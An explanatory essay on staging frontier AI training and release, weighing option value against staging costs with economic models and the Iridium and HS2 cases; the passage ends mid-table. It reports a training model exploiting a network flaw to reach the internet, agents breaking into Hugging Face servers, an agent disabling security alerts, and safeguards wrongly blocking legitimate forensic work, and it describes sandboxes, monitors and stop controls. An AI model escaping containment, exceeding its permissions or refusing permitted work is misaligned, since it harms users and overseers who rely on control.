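# Staged training and staged release of frontier AI: keeping options open or ending with incomplete systems

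## How frontier AI models are trained and released, and where the work can be divided

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Building one takes months of computation on thousands of specialised chips, and a release can make it available to millions of people. At several points the developer has a model that is partly trained, or trained but unreleased, and must decide whether to go on. *How we measure alignment*, from ChatGPT's developer OpenAI, describes one such decision. During reinforcement learning (RL), a later phase of training in which a model earns rewards for good results on tasks, OpenAI staff track how often the model shows signs of misbehaviour and how that changes from one training step to the next. These measurements inform the decision to continue, change or pause the run.

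A developer can also make a one-shot commitment, in which it commits all the resources at the start and plans no point at which to reconsider. Or it can divide the work into stages separated by decision points, where the developer, or someone with authority over it, chooses to continue, change course, wait or stop. Staged scaling divides training by increasing its size or length in steps, with a decision point between steps. Staged release does the same for access, making a model available in steps by model size, group of users or ability. Dividing the work creates option value, which is the worth of deciding later with more information. It also has a cost of staging, which is everything lost through the division, including extra compute, delay and a worse final result.

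A developer's remaining options at any point depend on what it has already done that it cannot undo, and this varies considerably from step to step.

### Test runs and pretraining

Developers seldom publish the decisions behind their models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, is one of the fuller recent accounts. It documents six openly released models, the largest of which has 375 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts, also called weights).

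The work starts with small-scale tests. The K2 Team trained models of several sizes, fitted a rule for how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) should change with scale, and applied it to the large runs. It chose its mix of training text by forecasting benchmark scores at full scale, and the forecasts were better for mixes with more web text. At this point almost everything is still open, including whether to build the large model at all, and the developer has used only the compute needed for the tests. The team made its main choices at this stage because the next phase takes most of the compute.

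That phase is pretraining, the first and usually longest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text and other data. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training lowers a quantity called the cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all N tokens. A model that assigned probability 1 to the right token every time would have a loss of zero.

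Once a training run starts, a model's number of layers and vocabulary are harder to change than its training data. The largest K2-Horizon model has 61 layers and a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, and changing either midway would in practice mean redoing much of the work. The team trained this model on 15.1 trillion tokens in two phases and changed the data mix for the second. They then increased the length of text the model can take in at once from about 8,000 tokens to 512,000, over four further stages and about 1.9 trillion tokens.

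Changes of this sort rely on checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training. Every K2-Horizon stage begins from the checkpoint that the previous stage produced. The team published 380 checkpoints, but a developer can save them on a timer without considering whether the run should continue, so the count doesn't show how often the team made that decision.

Checkpoints also let a developer return to an earlier point in training. While pretraining an earlier model, *K2-V2* (2025), the same team saw sudden jumps in the loss. It let training continue through a narrow spike that stayed below a preset threshold. After a cluster of wide spikes, it returned to an earlier checkpoint and abandoned the failed branch. A rollback recovers the earlier weights but not the compute or time spent since that checkpoint. How useful a mid-run checkpoint is as a model in its own right depends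 partly on the learning-rate schedule, which sets how the learning rate changes during the run.

### Reinforcement learning

The pretrained model contains a great deal of knowledge but is not yet a dependable assistant. To turn its largest model into an assistant, the K2 Team made five copies of a single checkpoint and trained each with RL in a different domain: search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and instruction following combined with declining to answer when appropriate. Merging the five sets of weights into one model took a few minutes. Tests of the merged model exposed gaps, such as trouble with unfamiliar software formats, which the team addressed with a final round of training on worked demonstrations. The RL and the training on demonstrations together took 13.3 days.

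Work like this is easy to divide because a developer can discard a bad branch and restart from the same checkpoint. The team did something similar with its smallest model. When mathematics training on a late checkpoint left the model's outputs with too little variety, the team switched to alternating rounds of mathematics and coding.

RL can also be a large commitment of compute. Reflection, the developer of an open model called Beam, ran RL for four weeks on 10,500 chips and generated more than 100 million attempts at tasks, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Beam's abilities kept improving as Reflection added compute, with no sign of a plateau. If that holds more widely, RL has no natural end, and developers have to decide when to stop a run.

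During RL, a model runs code, uses tools and sends requests, which can have effects that checkpoints cannot reverse. Restoring last week's weights does not take back a message the model has already sent to somebody else's server. According to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家, a model in training at OpenAI exploited a flaw in the configuration of the network's address system on 20 September 2026 and gained limited access to the internet, and the company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days.

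### From staff use to published weights

Internal deployment is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, before or without public release. IT之家 noted that a model deployed internally at OpenAI can have access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure. The developer keeps full control over that access and can narrow it at any time, then restore it after adding safeguards. OpenAI's account of its work on long-running models describes one such safeguard, a monitor that follows a model's whole course of action and can pause the session until the user has looked at it. Mistakes made before anyone intervenes still matter. In one case OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to cover security notifications and disabled the alerts.

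A company can offer the same model to outsiders in many ways. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged them in six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged access, hosted access, access through a cloud service or programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Staged release, as defined above, is broader than the second level because it covers any planned movement between levels. A company can also use several levels at once. Stability AI offered its image model Stable Diffusion both through a website and as a download, according to *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of the generative-AI supply chain.

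Access for selected users usually means that a chosen group uses the model on the developer's own computers or through a cloud service. General release gives the public the same kind of access. In both cases users don't receive the weights, so the developer can still change the model, block some requests or shut an account. The policy researcher Shevlane called this structured access, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises its purpose as letting the developer enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, banned accounts in 2026 after finding that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and used what it had found to strengthen its safeguards.

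However, withdrawing access to a hosted model only prevents future use. A banned user keeps the answers they have already received. Withdrawing a model after general release also creates a commercial problem, because customers who have built products on it have to rebuild them. Hosted access is therefore technically reversible, but it becomes harder to reverse the longer and more widely the model is used.

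Publishing the weights, by contrast, cannot be undone. Anyone can copy the files and run them on their own hardware, and at that point the developer loses control (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and users can remove the old version's safeguards. A developer can still choose which components to publish. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes fully open models, whose makers release source code, weights, training data and all other components, from downloadable ones, whose makers usually release the weights and architecture but withhold other parts. A developer that withholds training data at first can release it later. Reflection had two outside firms, Gray Swan and Irregular, test Beam before deployment. For an open-weight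 model, that is the last point at which the developer can respond to a bad result by keeping the weights private.

### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) is the most prominent current description of a process divided this way. The process has three stages. In research, staff train, test and use models inside sandboxes, closed-off computing environments that limit what a model can reach. In internal deployment, employees use the models for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company get access. A model advances to the next stage only after a safety review of whether its safeguards are sufficient for what it can do and what it can reach.

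The balance of protections shifts as a model moves from training to deployment. Early in training, OpenAI does not assume that a model is aligned (that it behaves as its developer intends), so it relies on containment and monitoring: virtual machines, network barriers around the whole cluster, and no live internet access. An assistant that has to work on real code and real websites cannot stay behind those barriers, so deployment relies more on the model's own alignment and on controls in the surrounding system. OpenAI adopted much of this after July 2026, when its agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also built a "Control Room" that, IT之家 reported, can halt further model output in research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order.

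Everything from the first test run to the end of RL falls within the research stage, so reviews between stages do not by themselves create decision points inside a training run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, similarly warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A decision point that comes only at release would miss them.

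Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. A model that reaches the framework's "High" level of dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before deployment. At the "Critical" level, it also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

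All of this comes from the company itself, and its own people conduct the reviews. Outsiders may soon be able to report more. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their access can include checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems.

### Two meanings of "incomplete"

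A developer that trains and releases a model in stages may stop partway and end up with an incomplete system, which can be either unfinished or restricted. An unfinished model is one whose training stopped earlier than planned. A restricted model is fully trained, but its developer has released it with some abilities blocked or available only to selected users.

An unfinished model needs more training, which takes more compute and may not go as well as an unbroken run would have, while a restricted model needs a change of permission. Users can find the two hard to tell apart because they see only that the model did not do the task. Hugging Face ran into a restriction, not a lack of training, when it tried to use closed models, among them Claude Opus, to reverse-engineer the attack after the July break-in. The models' safeguards misidentified the work as an attempted exploit and blocked it,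 CBS News reported, and the company turned to open-weight models for help.

"Unfinished" also makes sense only relative to a plan. The smallest K2-Horizon model was trained on about 5 trillion tokens, compared with 22 trillion for several of the larger models, but it is still finished because its developers intended a small model for phones. RL makes the term harder to apply. If more compute would have kept improving Beam, any version of it could be called unfinished, and the word would no longer distinguish between versions. The planned stopping point is the only usable reference, even if developers rarely announce it.

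### What the developer does not know

Staging is meant to help with three kinds of uncertainty, about technology, markets and policy.

The technological kind concerns what a larger model will be able to do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on this in November 2026, using log-perplexity, another name for cross-entropy loss. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on the company's main evaluation set, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a later model at about 0.76 began to answer long-standing open questions in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms per token, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct next token rose from roughly 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model. The new mathematical ability could not be predicted from such a smooth change alone, and Pachocki stressed that it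 was not obvious in advance which abilities would appear at which level. He expects more abilities to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

In response, he proposed staged scaling across the industry, with a first limit on development, stated requirements that developers must meet before passing it, and further limits after that. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman then took up the idea of successive thresholds, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. These limits need a common unit of measurement. One candidate is effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms so that models from different years can be compared. Pachocki prefers measurements such as perplexity. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed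 limit* raises two problems with perplexity: laboratories train on different data and split text into different tokens, and the measure may miss what a model gains in later training.

Markets can shift while a model is in training. CBS News reported that the Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight model Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch. Open-weight models also tend to be cheaper than closed ones. A developer that planned its prices a year earlier could not have known whether it would face that rival.

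Governments can also change the terms of a release late in the process. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns, with access approved customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

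## What phased commitment gains and what it costs

A developer that divides its work into stages can change its mind later, but pays extra for that option. Suppose a project costs 100 and is equally likely to be worth 180 or 40. A developer that commits to the whole project at the start pays 100 for an average value of 110, so it gains 10 on average.

Now suppose the developer spends 20 first and then runs a test that shows which case holds. Finishing costs another 90, made up of the remaining 80 and a cost of staging of 10. In the good case the developer finishes and gains 180 − 20 − 90 = 70. In the bad case it would have to spend 90 to get something worth 40, so it stops and loses the first 20. The average is

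½ × 70 + ½ × (−20) = 25

Staging is better than a one-shot commitment by 15 on average. The whole gain comes from stopping in the bad case, where the developer loses 20 instead of 60. This saves 20 on average, which is the option value. In the good case the developer pays an extra 10, which costs 5 on average.

Uncertainty alone therefore does not justify staging. If the project were worth either 120 or 100, the average would still be 110, but the developer would finish in both cases because even 100 is more than the 90 left to pay. The test would not change the decision, and the staged project would yield 0 after the cost of staging, compared with 10 for the one-shot commitment.

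### Waiting for news

The simplest form of option value comes from waiting. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, studied a firm that can pay for a project at any time but cannot get its money back. Their earlier working paper (1982) begins with a government that plans a canal through Everglades National Park. Building the canal would permanently damage the park, but the government can reverse a decision to wait at any time. It should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin.

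To find the margin, they let the project's value V move up and down at random, as share prices do in standard financial models, and kept its cost F fixed. For investors who are indifferent to risk, the firm should invest when V reaches a threshold V*:

V*/F = ε / (ε − 1), where ½σ²ε(ε − 1) + αε = r

Here α is the expected yearly growth of V, σ² is the variance of that growth, r is the interest rate, and ε is the solution greater than 1. If α is zero and σ² equals r, the second equation reduces to ε(ε − 1) = 2, so ε is 2 and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs. This threshold doesn't require extreme uncertainty. If σ² and r are both 0.02, the project's value typically moves by about 14% a year, compared with the paper's figure of 20% for the stock market. Under the same assumptions, undertaking a project worth exactly its cost would yield no net gain today,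 but the right to undertake it later is worth 25 cents for every dollar of cost.

A firm that waits also forgoes what the project would have earned. If the firm expects the value to fall by 5% a year, the threshold drops from 2 to 1.2 times the cost. McDonald and Siegel also considered an innovator whose product could suddenly become worthless because a competitor launches a better one. Their formula adds the yearly chance of this to the interest rate, so a 3% chance would lower the threshold from 2 to about 1.56.

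Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck turned this line of work into a general theory in their textbook *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that invests now gives up the option to invest later, and they count the value of that option as part of the project's cost. They treat a multistage project as a chain of options, in which paying for one stage buys the right to start the next.

### Learning by building

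Waiting helps only if useful information arrives without the firm doing the work. Pindyck (1992), in *Investments of Uncertain Cost*, distinguished two kinds of uncertainty about a project's cost. Technical uncertainty concerns how much time, effort and material the work will take, and a firm resolves it only by doing the work. Input cost uncertainty concerns the prices of labour and materials, which change whether or not the firm builds. Pindyck applied the analysis to the decision to start or continue building a nuclear power plant in the 1980s.

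A firm that is unsure about prices has a reason to wait, while a firm that is unsure whether a technique will work has a reason to start on a small scale. An AI developer faces both kinds of uncertainty. It can learn about a new law or the price of chips by waiting, but it learns what a larger model can do mainly by training one.

In *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, Majd and Pindyck (1987) modelled a firm that spends on a project in sequence, cannot build faster than a certain rate, and earns nothing until the project is complete. The firm can pause when prospects worsen and resume when they improve. They found that a firm that treats its spending plan as fixed can invest far too much, even when the finished project's value is only moderately uncertain.

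In their model, the firm should continue only while the project's value stays above a threshold, which falls as the work nears completion. A firm can therefore be right to finish a project that it would not start if it could choose again. In the worked example, a bad project will be worth 40 when finished, so the developer should stop if it has 90 left to pay but finish if it has only 35 left. In the second case it still makes a large loss overall, but stopping would no longer avoid most of that loss.

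Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, asked when to keep funding research that pays only if every stage is complete. Let C be the expected cost of finishing, μ the benefit the funder currently expects, and σ the standard deviation of that benefit, which measures how uncertain it still is. The funder should continue if

C ≤ E[Y | Y ≥ μ], where Y is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

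The right-hand side is the average of a bell curve centred on zero after cutting off everything below μ. The rule does not include money already spent.

If a funder expects to spend another 100 and is certain of the benefit, it should require a benefit of at least 100. If the standard deviation is 50, the minimum expected benefit under the rule is about 79. It falls to about 30 at a standard deviation of 100 and reaches zero at roughly 125. Beyond that point, the funder should continue even if it expects the finished project to be worth somewhat less than nothing, because it would stop before completing a project with a negative value. The bad outcomes lower the average, but in those cases the funder loses only what it spends before it finds out.

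The result depends on when the uncertainty clears. For this rule, Roberts and Weitzman assume that it shrinks in step with the remaining cost, but they also consider other patterns. An aircraft maker can learn a great deal for little money from wind-tunnel tests on small models, so a very lenient rule makes sense at the start. If most of the uncertainty remains until late in a large project, the rule for starting gets close to the ordinary one, under which the expected benefit has to cover the whole expected cost. A funder who can choose the order of the work should therefore begin with whatever gives the most information for its cost. The K2 Team's small test runs before its expensive pretraining follow this principle.

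Roberts and Weitzman assume that beliefs change gradually, and they largely leave sudden breakthroughs out of their analysis. This assumption fits frontier AI less well. Pachocki's figures for OpenAI's models suggest that new abilities can appear without much warning in the loss. If so, a series of reassuring intermediate results is weaker evidence about the next stage than Roberts and Weitzman's model implies.

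### The price of dividing the work

The worked example shows how much can go wrong before staging loses its advantage. Start with the cost of staging and call it k. Finishing then costs 80 + k, and the staged project yields

−20 + ½ × (180 − 80 − k) = 30 − k/2

At k = 10 this gives the 25 found earlier. At k = 40 it falls to 10, the same as the one-shot result, and finishing costs 120 instead of 80.

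That limit is high because the developer pays the extra cost only for projects it finishes. If the extra work falls in the first stage, the developer also pays for it in the bad case. The yield is then 30 − k, so staging loses its advantage when k reaches 20. Here, an extra cost reduces the yield twice as much if it comes in the first stage rather than later.

Investors in young companies face the same trade-off when they choose between paying in rounds and paying everything upfront. In Roth's model of venture finance, from Stanford's Graduate School of Business, the best path depends on how the efficiency gained by paying upfront compares with the value of waiting. Entrepreneurs may also be too optimistic about their own companies, and in the model the effect of this optimism on staging depends on how precise the information between rounds is.

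### A test that can be wrong

So far the test has been perfect. Suppose instead that it gives the right answer with probability p, whichever case holds, and that the developer follows it. A good project that passes gains 70, and a good project that the developer wrongly stops loses 20. A bad project that it stops also loses 20, while one that it wrongly finishes loses 70, because it has cost 110 and is worth 40. The average is

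½ × [70p − 20(1 − p)] + ½ × [−20p − 70(1 − p)] = 70p − 45

This falls to 10 when p is 55/70, or about 79%. A developer that staged its project around a test that is right three times out of four would therefore have done better to commit everything at the start. Below about 64%, the developer should ignore the test and finish regardless, in which case it has paid 10 for nothing and breaks even.

Stopping a good project costs the developer more than finishing a bad one. The developer forgoes 90 when it stops a good project, the difference between gaining 70 and losing 20, and wastes 50 when it finishes a bad one. A test that made no other errors could fail one in three good projects, or pass three in five bad ones, before the advantage disappeared. This comparison counts only the developer's own money. A dangerous model can also harm people outside the company, and counting that harm can easily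 make passing a bad model the worse mistake.

A developer can also check more often. Venture capitalists fund young companies in rounds and decide at each round whether to continue. In *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, Gompers (1995) studied a random sample of 794 venture-backed companies and found that investors monitored more often in industries with fewer tangible assets and more research spending. He attributes this to agency costs, the losses that arise when managers use investors' money in their own interest. He expects these losses to be higher where there is little to inspect or resell.

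The finding shows where investors want more decision points. It does not establish that the companies did better because of them, since investors may watch risky companies more closely. It also does not imply that AI developers should hold reviews as often, because each review takes resources and may not be precise enough to change the decision.

### Projects that nobody stops

Even a perfect test is useless if nobody acts on it. Let g be the share of failing projects that the developer finishes anyway. Each of them turns a loss of 20 into a loss of 70, and half of all projects are bad, so the staged yield is

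25 − ½ × 50g = 25 − 25g

This reaches 10, the amount a one-shot commitment would have earned, at g = 60%. Staging can therefore do as well as a one-shot commitment even with a fair amount of weakness in the people who make the decisions. If they finish every failing project, though, they break even at best.

Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, doubted that firms stop projects often enough for the theory of real options (options on projects rather than shares) to apply. The holder of a share option cannot influence the share price, and the option expires on a fixed date. But a firm that gets a bad result can try another technique or look for different customers, so it is seldom clear that the project has failed. Adner and Levinthal concluded that options reasoning suits decisions where the firm can set out its reasons for stopping in advance and will act on them, and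 that it suits open-ended exploration much less well.

The *Academy of Management Review* also published replies. *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity* (McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow, 2004) argued that the boundary was too narrow and defended broader uses of options reasoning in strategy. *Real Options Pricing and Organizations* (Kogut and Kulatilaka, 2004) put more weight on market prices, which can constrain a firm's estimates of what its options are worth.

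Both positions have some merit. The freedom to redirect a project is valuable in itself: if a developer finds a new use for its failing project that is worth more than the remaining 90, it should continue. But people who want to continue can nearly always describe such a use, and outsiders can't easily tell a real opportunity from an excuse. Knowing how often firms finish projects they should have stopped would settle the matter, but neither the theory nor the example provides that rate.

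The people running a project may also influence the test. *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (Cornelli and Yosha, 2003) models an entrepreneur whose investor can stop the funding after seeing early results. This gives the entrepreneur a reason for "window dressing", or improving the short-term figures without improving the company. In the worked example, window dressing makes failing projects look successful, so the 60% limit applies again.

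Suspecting manipulation does not help the investor much here. If every project passes, the test no longer separates good projects from bad ones, but the average project is still worth 110 with 90 left to pay, so the investor does best to continue. Cornelli and Yosha propose changing what the entrepreneur gains. The investor holds a security that it can convert into shares if the company looks promising. Manipulated results then make conversion more likely, and conversion reduces the entrepreneur's profits, so a well-designed security makes manipulation unattractive.

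An AI company that reviews its own models has a version of this problem, since the team supplying the results for the decision may also want its model to pass. The company has no obvious equivalent of the convertible security. Outside evaluators with access to checkpoints address the problem differently, by making it harder to present results as better than they are.

### Rivals and the cost of delay

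A decision point takes time, and a late project may be worth less. If delay reduces the value in the good case by d, staging yields 25 − d/2. This falls to 10 when d is 30, which makes the good project worth 150 instead of 180. Losing a sixth of the value to a faster competitor would therefore cancel the benefit of staging.

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models this competition directly. The preprint has not gone through peer review, and Qi labels it preliminary and incomplete. Two firms start developing a model at the same time. Quality improves the longer they work, but at a diminishing rate, and the first to release takes a share α of the market, which is more than half. A firm that releases at time t earns

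e^(−rt) × v(q(t)) × s

where r is the rate at which it discounts later income, v(q(t)) is what customers would pay for a model of that quality, and s is the firm's market share.

A firm without rivals releases its model once the percentage growth rate of quality falls to the discount rate. With a rival, each firm wants to release just before the other, which pushes the first release earlier until leading is worth no more than following. In Qi's numerical example, where α is 0.7, competition moves the release from 2.40 units of time to 0.38. On the quality curve Qi assumes, the model is then released at about 32% of its maximum quality instead of 91%. The best release time for society, counting the harm that poor models do, would be 2.64. Adding more firms makes the release even earlier.

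The paper's direction is plausible, but parts of it need correcting. Qi concludes that both firms release together and cites four frontier models launched between 12 and 24 November 2025 as confirmation. By the paper's own numbers, a firm whose rival releases at 0.38 would earn about 0.15 by releasing at the same time and 0.21 by waiting until 2.40. The payoffs therefore support one firm releasing early and the other later, and the November launches need another explanation.

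Qi's best-known claim, that a compulsory waiting period makes models worse, has a similar problem. Qi argues that firms would announce their models earlier to compensate for the wait, and development stops at the announcement. In the appendix, however, the delay reduces the payoffs from leading and following by the same factor, which cancels. Firms would therefore announce when they otherwise would have and only release later, so the equations do not show a loss of quality.

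Qi's model of staged release is simpler and does not depend on either claim. A firm first releases to a fraction b of the market, observes how much harm the model does, and then decides whether to widen access. The information is worth more when the harm is more uncertain. Waiting costs the firm the income from the rest of the market, (1 − b) × α × e^(−rt) × v(q(t)), which increases with the advantage of being first. Strong competition should therefore produce fewer and shorter stages. Qi only sketches the proof, but the mechanism is the same as in the worked example, with the forgone income replacing d.

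Firms could escape the race by committing to later release dates. In Qi's model, this works only if each firm can detect and punish the other's broken commitments. Firms can also stage a release by giving selected users early access, which the economist Joshua Gans has modelled.

### Partial products and indivisible projects

The example has assumed that a stopped project is worth nothing. If the first stage leaves something usable, stopping hurts less. Suppose the developer can sell the abandoned first stage for 10. The loss in the bad case shrinks from 20 to 10, and the staged yield rises from 25 to 30. In general, a partial product worth S adds S/2, because the developer falls back on it half the time. All four limits become easier to meet:

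| Staging loses its advantage when | No partial product | Partial product worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| The cost of staging reaches | 40 | 50 |
| The test's accuracy falls to | 79% | 71% |
| The share of failing projects finished anyway reaches | 60% | 67% |
| The value lost to delay in the good case reaches | 30 | 40 |

Each limit assumes that everything else goes to plan, but in practice several things usually go slightly wrong at once. For the project without a partial product, suppose that the cost of staging is 20, delay reduces the gain from a good project by 10, and the developer finishes one failing project in five. Every figure is well within its limit. A good project now gains 50 and bad projects lose 32 on average, so staging yields 9, compared with 10 for the one-shot commitment.

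Some projects have no useful halfway state. Satellite networks can often serve some customers before they are complete, while a railway such as Britain's High Speed 2 depends more on reaching the places it was meant to connect. For an indivisible project, where half is worth nothing, the first stage can produce only information, and the developer needs that information early. Let x be the amount spent before the test, and keep the cost of staging at 10. The staged yield is

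−x + ½ × [180 − (100 − x) − 10] = 35 − x/2

At x = 20 this is 25, as before. At x = 50 it is 10, the same as a one-shot commitment. A perfect test halfway through the original budget therefore gives the developer no net gain, even though stopping a bad project at that point would still be right.

Roberts and Weitzman draw a related distinction. Some projects bring no benefit until every stage is complete. In others, a firm could go ahead at any time and the remaining stages only add information, as when it could market a new product now or run more surveys first. They found that in the second type, the firm should gather more information when going ahead and giving up seem about equally good, and should choose immediately when one is clearly better.

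Building an AI model involves both types. Training resembles the first type when an unfinished model has little use on its own. After training, the developer could release the model immediately, so each trial with a limited group of users is an optional stage. A trial is worth running only if some result would lead the developer to release the model differently or hold it back.

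## Two large projects built in phases: satellite networks and High Speed 2

In the 1990s the American electronics company Motorola and its partners built Iridium, a satellite telephone network intended to connect callers anywhere on Earth. Its satellites flew in low Earth orbit, close enough to reach a handheld phone, but each passed overhead in minutes. A call would drop unless another satellite came into view before the first one set. According to Time magazine, Iridium needed 66 satellites to work properly, so its owners had to pay for almost the whole network before they could sell a reliable service.

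They spent more than $5 billion on a plan that dated from 1990, when a mobile phone was the size of a lunch box and cost thousands of dollars. Blank (2010), an entrepreneur who uses Iridium as a warning to other new companies, recalls that consultants forecast 42 million customers by 2002. Ordinary mobile networks then spread through the places where people made most of their calls, so satellite phones were useful mainly in remote areas. The company's leaders never revised their customer targets to match, according to *Case study*, a summary by the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, the US government's statistical agency for science.

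Iridium's service opened on 1 November 1998. According to NYU Stern's *Iridium*, the phone was larger than an ordinary mobile and needed a clear line of sight to a satellite. It could also switch to a local mobile network where one existed. Motorola had originally promised close to 5 million users by the end of the decade, but W. P. Carey School of Business' *Iridium's house of cards* (2005) puts the actual number at about 20,000. Time reports 10,000 subscribers against a forecast of 500,000. Even the higher count is only 4% of the lower forecast. At the $50 a month that Motorola had once expected to charge, 20,000 subscribers would bring in $12 million a year, excluding call charges.

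The company missed an interest payment in July 1999 and filed for bankruptcy on 13 August, nine months after opening. In 2000 new owners bought the satellites for $25 million, or half a cent for every dollar spent developing them, according to SatNews' *An Iridium Story of Never Say Die* (2009). They turned to industrial customers and kept the network running. The satellites were worth operating at that price, although the customers they attracted had never justified the cost of building them.

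Better decision points would have helped Iridium even without a different network. Development began in 1991 and the first launches came in 1997. Over those six years mobile coverage was visibly spreading and handsets were shrinking, so the company could have learned a good deal about demand before launching any satellites. But it could learn how many people in remote places would pay for a satellite phone only once the phones were on sale, and to find that out cheaply it would have needed a smaller network that worked.

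### A satellite network that grows with demand

In his 2003 master's thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), *Enhancing the economics of satellite constellations via staged deployment and orbital reconfiguration*, Chaize worked out how to design a satellite constellation that is deployed in stages. He and his supervisors, Olivier de Weck and Richard de Neufville, developed the approach in a 2004 paper, *Staged Deployment of Communications Satellite Constellations in Low Earth Orbit*.

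Engineers traditionally forecast the number of users, fix a capacity to match, and look for the best constellation (set of satellites) of that size. Chaize instead starts with a smaller, cheaper constellation and enlarges it only if demand grows. The designer therefore looks for a path of constellations, each of which the operator can turn into the next. The best first constellation on such a path may cost more than the cheapest one of the same size.

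To compare paths, Chaize runs them through different demand scenarios and varies both the discount rate and the volatility, meaning how widely demand swings. A small example shows why the swings matter. Suppose a network opens with 50,000 users, and every two years that number is equally likely to double or halve. After six years the possibilities are:

| Users after six years | Probability |
|---|---|
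| 400,000 | 1 in 8 |
| 100,000 | 3 in 8 |
| 25,000 | 3 in 8 |
| 6,250 | 1 in 8 |

The network grows to about 98,000 users on average, but in half of all cases it loses at least half its users. A company that builds for 400,000 users at the start has the right capacity in one case out of eight. If it starts with capacity for 50,000 instead, it pays for the largest network only if it has enough customers to need it.

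Staging also saves money by delaying spending, even if the operator eventually builds everything. At a discount rate of 10%, spending $1 billion in six years is equivalent to spending $564 million today.

Enlarging a satellite constellation involves more than adding satellites, because they have to be spaced so that together they cover the ground, and a large network needs different spacing from a small one. Scialom (2003), another MIT thesis, sets out a method for enlarging a constellation by launching new satellites and moving the old ones.

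Some moves are far cheaper than others. A lower satellite sees less of the Earth's surface, so a lower constellation needs more satellites but can handle more calls in any one area. An operator could therefore start high and later bring its satellites down to join new ones. Lowering a satellite from 1,600 to 800 kilometres takes a total change in speed of about 0.4 kilometres per second. Turning the plane of its orbit takes

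Δv = 2v sin(θ/2)

where v is the satellite's speed and θ is the angle of the turn. At 800 kilometres v is about 7.5 kilometres per second, so a turn of 30 degrees takes about 3.9, nearly ten times as much as the descent.

The fuel needed, as a share of the satellite's mass before the move, is 1 − e^(−Δv/u), where u is the exhaust speed. With simple thrusters (u about 2.2 kilometres per second), the descent uses about a sixth of the mass and the turn more than four-fifths. A satellite can reasonably carry reserve fuel for the descent, but fuel for the turn would leave little mass for anything else, so an operator that wants orbits in new planes will generally launch new satellites into them.

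The operator has to load the spare fuel before the first launch, when it doesn't yet know whether it will expand. Chaize treats such features as real options on a larger network.

Chaize finds that staging can cut a network's lifetime cost by about 30%. This figure excludes the cost of the features that make expansion possible, which he says must be compared with the saving. For a network with an expected lifetime cost of $5 billion, staging would save money only if the spare fuel, heavier launches and other preparation cost less than about $1.5 billion. The operator pays for this preparation even if demand collapses and the spare fuel is never used.

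A cost comparison can also leave out revenue. Science Trends' *A New Cost-Effective Deployment Strategy For Satellite Constellations*, which describes later research by the engineer Koki Ho's group, gives two conditions for staging a worldwide network: demand must be spread evenly over the globe, and the first customers must accept fairly poor service from the few satellites in view. Neither condition is likely to hold, because the profitable customers are concentrated in places such as Europe and the United States and can often choose a competitor.

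Iridium competed with ordinary mobile phones, and a more limited service would have made it even harder to win customers. Staging would probably not have made the company profitable, because 20,000 subscribers could hardly have supported even a much smaller network. But the owners would have learned how weak demand was after spending less.

### High Speed 2 and its cancelled phases

Britain's High Speed 2 (HS2) did have stages. The government planned a new railway from London to Birmingham, with branches continuing to Manchester and Leeds, and the Department for Transport divided the work into four parts. The National Audit Office's *HS2* (2024), a report from the UK's public spending watchdog, describes how far each had got by September 2023:

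| Phase | Route | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | London to the West Midlands | Under construction |
| 2a | West Midlands to Crewe | Early site works, with major construction on hold |
| 2b western leg | Crewe to Manchester | Bill before Parliament |
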